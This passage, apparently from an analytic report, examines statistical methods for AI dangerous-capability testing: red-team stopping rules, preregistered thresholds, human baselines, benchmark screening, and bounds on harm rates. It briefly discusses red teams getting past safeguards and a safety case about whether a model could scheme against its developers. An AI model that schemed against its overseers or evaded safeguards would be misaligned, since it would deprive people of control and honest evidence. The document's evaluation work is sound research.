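Under this rule, experts testing an AI would explore freely, write down what they think they have found, and then check it with a fixed test on new items. More free probing would not count as a check. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) argues that repeating exploratory research does not make it confirmatory, because discovering something and testing it require different designs.

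Tukey's rule guards against patterns that arise by chance, but some red-teaming findings don't need that safeguard. If a biologist gets a model to produce dangerous instructions that would really work, one transcript is enough to show that the model can do it. The developer shouldn't wait for a second study before acting. It does need a second study to support more general claims, such as how often the model will do this or whether the instructions would help a novice.

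The model also changes between the two stages, whereas a disease stays much the same after a pilot study. A developer that learns of a failure will usually try to train it out of the model, so the confirmatory test measures a different model from the one the experts explored.

Some statisticians reject a sharp division between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. *Exploratory data analysis and confirmatory data analysis are the same thing* (2025) treats both as ways of checking a statistical model and as belonging together. Tukey thought it would often be foolish to run a confirmatory analysis without an exploratory one alongside it. A company that followed his advice would have some people probe its AI freely both before it wrote its benchmarks and while it ran them.

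Exploratory research tends to earn less prestige than confirmatory research. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* notes that exploratory analysis has not been a path to publication. According to Herrmann and colleagues, most machine learning experiments are exploratory, but researchers present them as confirmatory. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) presents a debate about whether researchers on language software should register their plans before an experiment. One speaker fears that registration would become a mark of prestige and lead supervisors to steer students away from exploring. A company that rewards its staff for clean, comparable scores could discourage exploration in the same way.

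### Hazards before risks

Safety engineers also identify hazards before they measure them. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, sets out eight steps. After documenting their approach, staff identify hazards by analysing the hardware, software, interfaces, intended use and past accident records. They then rate each hazard by severity and probability, choose ways to reduce the risk, and check that these work. They may repeat steps. This order is hard to dispute, since nobody can estimate the probability of an accident they haven't thought of.

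But the standard only partly supports exploring first, because it fixes the scales before anyone looks for hazards. A catastrophic accident, for instance, is one that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Staff need formal approval to use other definitions. For AI, the equivalent of these definitions would be a capability threshold written before exploring.

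AI developers also lack much of what makes the method work. An engineer knows what each part of a braking system is for and can ask what would happen if it failed. Developers don't specify a language model's abilities one by one when they train it, and people use it for almost anything, so testers have no list of parts and no single intended use to work through. Accident records don't help much with catastrophes that haven't happened. Someone misusing a model is also trying to find its weaknesses, a problem that brake engineers don't face.

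The Department of Defense acknowledges part of this problem for ordinary software. It accepts that the probability of a software failure "cannot be based on historical data", and has engineers consider how much control the software has over the hardware instead. With AI, testers have to replace much of the design analysis with probing. This makes exploring more important than it is in engineering, but leaves testers without a blueprint to check their list of hazards against.

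### When can exploring stop?

Unlike a benchmark, which ends after its last item, a red team can always try something else, so it has to decide when to stop. Software testers have the same problem with fuzzers, programs that feed other software a stream of generated inputs to look for errors. A fuzzer "can literally run forever", according to *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024). One solution is to stop when discoveries become rare, for example when the fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches of a program's code in 15 minutes.

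Red teams can use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge how rare discoveries have become. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German naval codes during the Second World War. Ecologists now use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will be from a species they haven't yet recorded.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a red team has recorded 200 failures and sorted them into 40 types, 12 of which appear only once. To estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new type, the team divides the number of types that appear once by the total number of failures:

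12 ÷ 200 = 0.06, or 6%

The estimate comes from imagining that each of the 200 failures in turn came last. That failure would have been new only if its type appeared nowhere else in the record, which is true of 12 of them. The next failure should therefore have about a 6% chance of being new, and the team would need about 17 more failures, on average, to find another new type. The team might decide in advance to stop when the estimate falls to 2%.

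*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, tries the method on simulated codebreaking. After 2,000 messages, 802 of the three-letter keys had appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated 40.1% chance that the next message has a new key. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% had a key not already seen.

The 6% is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often an attempt will succeed or how bad a new type would be, and the rarest failure may be the worst. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts its findings. If the team merges the 12 rare types into broader ones, the estimate drops to zero even though there is no new evidence.

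Two hundred failures is also a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews guarantees under which the true chance could differ from its expected value by about 15 percentage points at 95% confidence, before counting the error in the estimate itself. These guarantees cover the worst case, so the error will usually be smaller. Still, a team shouldn't read much into a fall from 6% to 4%.

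The biggest difficulty is that the method assumes independent draws, meaning that each failure comes from the same unchanging source and is unaffected by earlier ones. A red team deliberately breaks this assumption by choosing each step based on the last. Suppose the teacher gets one sick note and spends the rest of the afternoon asking for more. Her record fills with repeats, and the estimate falls only because she has stopped looking elsewhere.

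*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies this effect in fuzzers that adapt as they run. Such a fuzzer becomes more likely to find a particular error over time, so its early record makes the remaining risk look too small. Estimates designed for fuzzers that don't adapt were substantially too low. A tester who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer than expected to reach the intended level of risk.

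The estimate can also be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a single run enters a rarely visited part of a program and reaches more than 1,000 new pieces of code at once. The usual formula then gives a "probability" of about 10, which is impossible. The paper's alternative counts the runs that reached something unique, rather than every unique thing they reached, and gives 3%. In tests on real programs, using the usual formula to decide when to stop wasted seven times as much time as using the alternative. A red team could similarly count sessions instead of failures, so that twenty failures found in one session aren't treated as twenty separate discoveries.

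*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) offers some help with choosing where to search. Its method uses a separate Good–Turing estimate for each expert to decide whom to ask next. A manager could let a chemist stop if the chemist's last fifty finds were all familiar types of failure, while a linguist who keeps finding new types continues. The manager would still have to trust both to report everything, because a falling rate of discovery may reflect declining candour, as *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) points out.

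These estimates can help a team decide how to spend its next week, but they can't show that a model is safe. Finishing a benchmark doesn't mean testers have seen enough either, because the benchmark ends where its writers stopped adding items. Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the limits on what a result can prove apply to both adaptive red-teaming and benchmarks.

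### Drawing the line after seeing the model

Staff at a company that explores first know roughly what the model can do by the time they pick a cut-off score, and they may have a release date. They may then put the cut-off just above the model's score, even if nobody is being dishonest. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) warns of a "garden of forking paths", in which researchers who have already seen their data make a series of sensible choices to suit it and end up with an unreliable result.

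The paper's remedy is to explore first, then register the hypotheses and methods of a separate study before seeing its data. In AI testing, that study needs a new model, not just new questions, because the testers already know how strong the model they explored is. The school can use what it learns from this year's chatbot to set a cut-off for next year's, whose score nobody knows yet. So the remedy works well for a series of similar models but badly for the first model with a new ability, where exploring matters most.

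In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, developers decide how much risk they will accept and set their initial cut-off scores before the final training run, partly to keep release deadlines from weakening the rules. Open-ended red-teaming follows during training, and developers update the cut-offs if it turns up something significant. Ideally a regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does by requiring less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

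This answers much of the objection, but it also concedes that some numbers can be set before exploration. Only the final tasks and cut-off scores have to come afterward. Developers may still revise these "as needed", which lets them raise an inconvenient cut-off. A company could prevent this with a rule that red-team findings can lower a cut-off immediately, but any increase applies only to later models.

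## Why fix the tests and numbers first?

A company that may revise its cut-off scores "as needed" will be most tempted to do so when a finished model has just exceeded one. This is the main reason for fixing tests and numbers before anyone sees the results. Supporters add that fixed tests make models comparable and cost little enough to run on every model. Outsiders can also check a model's results against a number stated in advance.

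### Rules written before the results

Most developers' safety policies contain if-then commitments, which require the company to apply certain safeguards or stop if a model reaches a capability threshold. A limit set in advance makes it harder to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that such a limit ties the result to a decision, so nobody can produce a worrying estimate and then ignore it. Their argument is about limits on estimated risk, but it applies to cut-off scores too.

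Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and later concluded that the policy had made it require safeguards before launching a model (Anthropic, 2026). To comply with its own rules on chemical and biological weapons, the company built classifiers that block dangerous content, and it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own assessment, but the safeguards exist. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

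But in the same announcement, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not have adequate safeguards ready in time. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that an escape clause in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They think it is better to drop the commitment honestly than to leave in place a promise that the company would not have kept.

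Other companies have also loosened their rules. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' policies and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. Of these, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. The count excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the policies became weaker overall. But developers repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind once gave "2x" as an example of how much a model would have to accelerate research and development to reach one threshold. The next version required only substantial acceleration, although the announcement described the thresholds as "sharpened".

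Writing a number down therefore doesn't stop a company from changing it, but it does let others notice the change. Zhu could catch DeepMind's change only because the 2x was on record.

Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company has more reason to produce a low estimate when it can't move the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as a reason for changing its policy. Reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached them.

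### What preregistration would require

Preregistration is meant to protect the measurement as well as the limit. Before seeing results, researchers file a dated plan for what they will measure, how they will measure it, and how they will interpret the outcome. Others can then compare the plan with what the researchers did.

The registered plan has to fix the elicitation as well as the cut-off score. In the French essay example, the school's cut-off was 14 out of 20. The chatbot scored 11 on its own, and 15 with a dictionary and the best of three attempts. A head teacher who has registered only the cut-off can still choose which score to report. The elicitation includes the version of the model, the tools, the number of attempts, and whether the best or the average attempt counts. The plan should also specify which answers the testers will discard and what the school will do if the chatbot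 reaches the cut-off.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting on tests, would have designers register a plan before they build the test. The plan would state what they want to measure, what types of task they will use, and how they will decide which tasks to include. Without such a plan, a developer that wanted a low score could leave out the tasks its models do best.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example of a full decision rule. Before testing starts, a developer tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of these five things happen:

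- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model.
- The red team's success rate in getting past the safeguards is at least 40%.
- Internal tests show a "major" increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks a safe release would need stronger protections.

Two of the five conditions depend on red-teaming and expert opinion, so a developer can decide how to treat such findings before knowing what they are. But the example also shows how a fixed rule can fail. A model that improved novices' results by 60 points and failed to block the red team 90% of the time might meet only two conditions and so keep its old risk level. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets developers change their interpretation after registering it if they say so. A stricter version could let them depart from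 the rule only to raise the risk level.

A dated plan doesn't prove that nobody looked at the results early. A developer could test its model in private, learn that it scores 58%, and then register a cut-off of 60%. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap test runs on AI are a reason to preregister, although some researchers think they make preregistration pointless. The paper's reasoning is that researchers who can run another version for almost nothing may keep going until one gives the result they want, and readers won't see the others.

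The surest protection is to register the test plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that this is practical. Its researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their data, configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds and a rule for which future models would qualify. They then tested the six qualifying models that came out later.

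Registration could do harm if it stopped testers from improving the elicitation. If a tester discovers halfway through that a different prompt raises the score from 58% to 70%, the developer should use the higher figure, even though the prompt wasn't in the plan. Treating the registered elicitation as a minimum would solve this, since testers could add to it but not cut it back. They could also explore freely, as long as they labelled those findings as exploratory.

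Registration can also make projects longer and more stressful, according to scientists in research cited by *Reproducibility* (2025), though they recommended it overall. AI developers had barely begun registering their tests in spring 2025. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports stated concretely what results would have overturned its conclusions.

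### Novices, experts and the cut-off score

A cut-off can be wrong even if a company registers it and keeps to it. Testers often base it on how well people do on the same test.

A baseline from novices gives a low cut-off. In another invented example from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, science and engineering undergraduates average 60% on a multiple-choice test on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model can't give expert-level help, since choosing an answer from a list is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model can give such help, so the developer tests it further.

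A baseline from experts gives a higher cut-off. If experts averaged 80% on the same test, a model that scored 70% would need more testing under the novice rule but not under the expert rule. The novice rule is safer if people well below expert level can do severe harm.

People also disagree about who counts as an expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives a hypothetical example of 15 specialists who average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The microbiologists among them average 71.2% on one topic in their own field and 58.3% on a topic outside it. A model that scored 65% would beat the average expert but score below the microbiologists on the topic in their field. With only 15 people, even its lead over the average expert could be due to chance.

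Whether a model passes can also depend on which human score it is compared with. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgement in research, recruited 24 experienced researchers and paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. If two experts score 50% and 70%, this method gives a baseline of 70%, while averaging gives 60%, so a model that scores 65% would pass only if the experts' scores were averaged.

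Time, tools and pay also affect the human baseline. Bored experts in a hurry will produce a low one, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Good practice is to use rested, well-paid experts and give them a whole day, but this raises the baseline and therefore the cut-off, which suits a developer that wants its model to stay below it. Readers often can't tell which kind of baseline a report uses. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited reports on 101 benchmarks for models that handle images and text. It found human baselines in 49 of them, and only one stated a time limit.

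Some developers report no human scores. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison was uneven on one test, where the experts had to find every correct option but the model had to pick only one.

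When testing people is too expensive or legally difficult, developers can ask experts to choose the cut-off directly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes an imaginary panel of eight biosecurity specialists who revise their judgements over three rounds (a Delphi process). They agree that scores from 45% to 65% are moderately concerning and that anything higher is highly concerning. This avoids tired test-takers, but the cut-offs then depend on the specialists' sense of how the test relates to real harm.

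### Good, not perfect

Raman and colleagues propose setting rough thresholds now because society can't wait for better data from a catastrophe. They want these thresholds low enough to allow for error, because testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability and attackers can get around almost all current safeguards.

They want the widest margins for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and the developer can't recall. They suggest setting the threshold for these models about halfway between novice and expert level. On the laboratory test above, where novices score 60% and experts 80%, this could mean a threshold of 70%.

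A margin can also allow for statistical uncertainty. Suppose a company's limit is an uplift of 10 percentage points, and a trial finds 7 points with a confidence interval from 2 to 12. Because the interval extends above the limit, Raman and colleagues would have the company run a larger trial before concluding that the model is below it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, justifies margins on the practical ground that developers can't test a model constantly, so the warning has to come while the model is still some distance from the capability threshold. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that this assumes the gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability is large enough for testers to notice and stop. If a model goes from 50% to 85% between two tests, a cut-off of 70% gives no more warning than one of 80%.

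Margins can also be too wide. Raman and colleagues would treat a small increase as a reason to look more closely, rather than count every detectable improvement as intolerable, which would give developers a reason to avoid sensitive tests.

A rough threshold may be enough for a company that has already decided to be cautious, but it is less useful for convincing anyone else. Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models clearly came close to a threshold, but the tests couldn't show whether they had crossed it. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a margin of safety. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its case.

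### The same questions for every model

Asking every model the same questions lets a developer compare scores from one model to the next, which is rarely possible with red teams' reports. With a series of scores, the developer can see how fast its models are improving and estimate when one might reach a threshold.

Small changes in a test's format can distort a comparison between models. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which they had to choose one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they had to find all the correct answers. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling. Anyone who relied on the first result would have missed a real improvement in a worrying skill.

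Comparing models with one another can also hide how capable all of them have become. Suppose a developer considers a new model safe if it scores no more than 5 points above the best model already available. Five releases later, the accepted score could be 25 points higher, although no single increase looked alarming. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls this a "ratcheting" effect, and Raman and colleagues object to such comparisons for the same reason, especially for open-weight models. A cut-off tied to human performance doesn't drift this way, which is a good reason to collect human baselines despite the trouble involved.

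The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that developers can often raise their scores on a fixed benchmark without reducing the risk it is meant to track. Comparisons over time are therefore most trustworthy when the developer could not train on the questions and was not rewarded for a particular score.

### Screening with benchmarks

Raman and colleagues describe a version of the screen-first approach that Barrett and colleagues proposed in 2024. Developers would run open benchmarks on all models, and experts would then red-team those whose scores suggest a high potential for misuse. Raman and colleagues consider red-teaming more accurate, partly because experts can work with details too sensitive for a public test.

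An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. The benchmark flags 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Red-teaming catches 95% of the dangerous models it examines.

If experts red-team all 100 models, they catch 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 dangerous ones on average. If they screen with the benchmark first, it flags 8 of the 10 dangerous models and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. The experts then examine 17 models and catch 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 dangerous ones. Screening saves 83 red-team exercises but lets through 1.9 more dangerous models on average.

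The table adds two other policies. One lowers the benchmark's cut-off so that it flags 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. The other skips the benchmark and picks 17 models at random.

| Policy | Red-team exercises | Dangerous models caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team every model | 100 | 9.5 |
| Screen first | 17 | 7.6 |
| Screen with a lower cut-off | 27 | 8.6 |
| Red-team 17 models at random | 17 | 1.6 |

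Screening is far better than choosing models at random if experts have time for only 17 exercises, but worse than examining every model if they have time for 100. Abandoning the screen takes about 44 more exercises for each extra dangerous model caught, which may still be worthwhile if that model could help someone start an epidemic. Lowering the cut-off catches almost one more dangerous model with ten more exercises, so it makes sense to try this first.

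The right choice also depends on how many models need testing. A developer that releases ten a year could red-team them all, but a government that wanted to check thousands of modified open-weight models could not. Without a benchmark, the government might realistically not test them at all. Koessler and colleagues recommend a first filter that takes even less work, the amount of computing power used in training. The European Union's AI Act already applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But computing power is a much less reliable sign of danger than a test of what the model can do.

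The calculation may understate the risk of screening, because it assumes the benchmark always misses 20% of dangerous models. If all ten dangerous models had the same new ability and the benchmark had no questions about it, the screen could miss all ten. A developer could guard against this by also red-teaming a few randomly chosen low scorers. In the example, 2 of the 83 models that the benchmark clears are dangerous, so examining ten of the 83 would catch only about 0.2 dangerous models on average. The random checks would therefore be more useful for discovering a gap in the benchmark that affects many models than for finding a single dangerous model.

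Screening also stops saving work once most models score high, because experts still have to run an exercise for each model it flags. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. These results no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either.

### What an outsider can check

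Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. "Substantially more useful than the internet" is too vague, since two careful people could disagree about what is substantial. A threshold such as "at least 70% on these 200 questions, with these tools and the best of five attempts" is specific enough. It may still measure the wrong thing, but an outsider can tell whether the model reached it, and can criticise the choice of 70%.

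Outsiders need more than the score to interpret a test result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to publish the score ranges that would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and to say whether they chose those ranges before or after the test. If some details are too hazardous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the report.

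An outsider also has to know which version of the rule applies. Zhu found that when developers explained policy revisions in some way, the explanations did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes. For about half of these, the explanation named the general kind of commitment but not the particular change. Weakened commitments went unidentified more often than strengthened ones, at 70% against 52%. Language models did much of the classification and no second person checked it independently, so the exact figures are uncertain. Zhu recommends that developers list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough.

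Even with a stable rule and a published score, outsiders can't tell how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's ability. *Declare and Justify* points out that many safety claims assume a model probably lacks a dangerous ability if testers can't get it to do well on stand-in tasks. But a capable model can also score low if the testers don't try hard enough. To check for this, an outsider needs access to the model and enough time to try other prompts and tools.

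This is why it matters who sets the threshold and who runs the test. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. An outside body that set the threshold but relied on the company's score would still depend on the company's elicitation. If it also ran the test, it could check both the score and the elicitation.

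## How much does a clean result prove?

A single reproducible success shows that a model has an ability, but no number of failures can prove that it lacks one. Failures are still evidence that the ability is missing, and that evidence is stronger the harder the testers tried.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small models trained to be safe. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers let its answers vary and drew 10,000 for each question, it answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A test that asked Olmo each question once would have given an almost clean result.

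### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same small chance p of answering any prompt harmfully, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

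p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate after 300 clean prompts is about 1%, because a model with a higher rate would have produced at least one harmful response more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

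Kaur applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model passes all 520, the exact upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. The clean result therefore doesn't rule out about 5,700 harmful answers to a million similar requests.

The bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on how likely different rates seemed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting answers when no events have been observed, and recommends using whatever is already known. It also warns that treating the upper bound as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions later. For example, the upper bound is about 3% for a model with no harmful answers in 100 prompts, but about 2% for a model with five in 520. A company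 that ranked models by their upper bounds would rate the second as safer, although the first may only have been tested less.

The bound also depends on what counts as one trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) checked an automated evaluator for false alarms and found none in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Dividing the same results into 54 smaller units lowered the bound to 5.4%.

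### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur, of the security company APIsec's research arm, measures the strength of a clean result with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a dangerous model produces a clean result divided by the chance that an acceptable model does. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 greatly reduces them.

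Suppose a dangerous model answers 0.1% of prompts harmfully and an acceptable one 0.05%. For 520 prompts:

- Chance that the dangerous model passes: 0.999^520 = 59.4%
- Chance that the acceptable model passes: 0.9995^520 = 77.1%
- Likelihood ratio: 0.594 ÷ 0.771 = 0.77

Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable should lower their estimate that it is dangerous from 50% to 44% after a clean result. The change is small partly because the two models are similar, and partly because the dangerous model passes 59.4% of the time. Even if the acceptable model never answered harmfully, a clean result would lower the estimate only to 37%.

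A clean result is much stronger evidence when harm is more common. If the dangerous model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the acceptable one 0.5%, the ratio falls to 0.07, and a 50% chance of danger drops to about 7%. Even one harmful answer in 520 would then favour the acceptable model, since the dangerous one would give about five on average. Kaur calculates that for 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful answer if the dangerous model's rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker below that. This is her reply to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. Her calculation concerns how often a model does harm. One reproduced example is still far stronger evidence than a clean result when the question is whether a model can produce a particular harmful output at all.

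The same formula gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen ratio:

n ≈ −ln(ratio) ÷ (p × (1 − r))

Here p is the dangerous model's harm rate, and r is the acceptable harm rate divided by p. The table gives Kaur's exact results for r = 0.5.

| Dangerous model's harm rate | Prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
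| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a model is dangerous need to fall depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, a clean result has to cut them a hundredfold to justify release. If other evidence has already brought the odds down to 1 to 10, a tenfold cut is enough.

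### Harms too rare for a benchmark

Kaur assumes that a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. A clean benchmark result then can't even halve the odds that a model is dangerous if a dangerous model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Nobody has measured the rates for particular kinds of weapons misuse well, so she doesn't claim that any of them is this rare. But if one is, she thinks developers should rely on other evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

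The limit of 100,000 is open to question. Angell and colleagues drew 3.13 million answers from each of their five models and used software to mark them. That was affordable because the models were small, and human experts couldn't have marked so many. But the answers came from only 313 questions, so they provide little evidence about how the models would answer other questions.

Kaur acknowledges that her boundary would move if testers found a method whose required effort grew more slowly as harm became rarer. Importance sampling may be such a method. Researchers alter a model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its answers, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, they count each instance of that answer as a thousandth of an instance. Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate harm rates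 of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Plain sampling would have needed 10 to 20 times as many.

The gains in efficiency can be much larger for rarer events. Plain sampling may take about a million answers to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated rates as low as one in a billion. In the tests that were easiest to verify, its method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million.

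These results weaken the claim that rare harms can't be measured, but developers can't yet use them to certify a leading model. Yang and colleagues' largest model had only about 2.6 billion parameters. Both teams needed access to the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have.

Both methods also estimate the risk from one prompt at a time, and a small change of wording can greatly change the estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to get past the safeguards. For one question, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An extremely low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the risk from another.

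Forecasting can help estimate the risk from prompts that nobody has tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked at how the risk from the worst prompts grew as they tried more prompts, and extended the trend. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, which is no longer true if an attacker invents a new approach.

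To show that a model lacks an ability, developers may need evidence other than its behaviour in tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests to argue that a model lacked the awareness and stealth to scheme against its developers. Traditional safety engineers also use formal analysis, operating experience, and independent assessment. But developers have no operating experience with a new model, and language models are so complicated that formal analysis is difficult.

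### Prompts that fail together

Because prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, a benchmark's 520 prompts may be worth far fewer independent ones. To find out how many, testers can divide the number of prompts by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ρ measures how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts per group and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts then give as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. With the same ρ, the school's 1,000 sick-note requests, written from three templates, would give only as much information as about 30 independent ones.

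Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. Either method requires developers to report how they grouped their prompts, which they almost never do. She gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so nobody else can work out how often a user would have received a harmful response.

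### One campaign is one trial

The teacher's 40 attempts at sick notes in an afternoon weren't 40 independent trials, because the teacher chose each one based on the last. Kaur counts a whole campaign of adaptive red-teaming, whether open-ended or targeted, as one trial, however many prompts it contains. A second trial means starting again with a different tester, or at least a new random start if software does the probing, and carrying nothing over from the first.

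This leaves very few trials. After three clean campaigns, the exact upper bound on the chance that another would find something is 63%, which is too high to be useful. But the likelihood ratio can still be strong if a campaign would nearly always find the danger in a dangerous model and seldom report danger in a safe one.

Suppose testers find danger in 90% of campaigns against dangerous models and wrongly report it in 10% of campaigns against safe ones. The chance of a clean result is 10% for a dangerous model and 90% for a safe one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. One clean campaign therefore divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. In the earlier comparison between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much.

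The first three rows below use rates that Kaur made up to illustrate the point. The last row adds a campaign that misses fewer dangerous models.

| Reports danger in dangerous models | Reports danger in safe models | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance of danger, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.01 | 1% |

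A red team that reports only that it catches 90% of dangerous models could belong in any of the first three rows. Once false alarms are fairly rare, the strength of a clean result depends mostly on the share of dangerous models that testers miss. Reducing misses from 10% to 1% makes a clean result ten times as strong, while eliminating the remaining false alarms would hardly change it.

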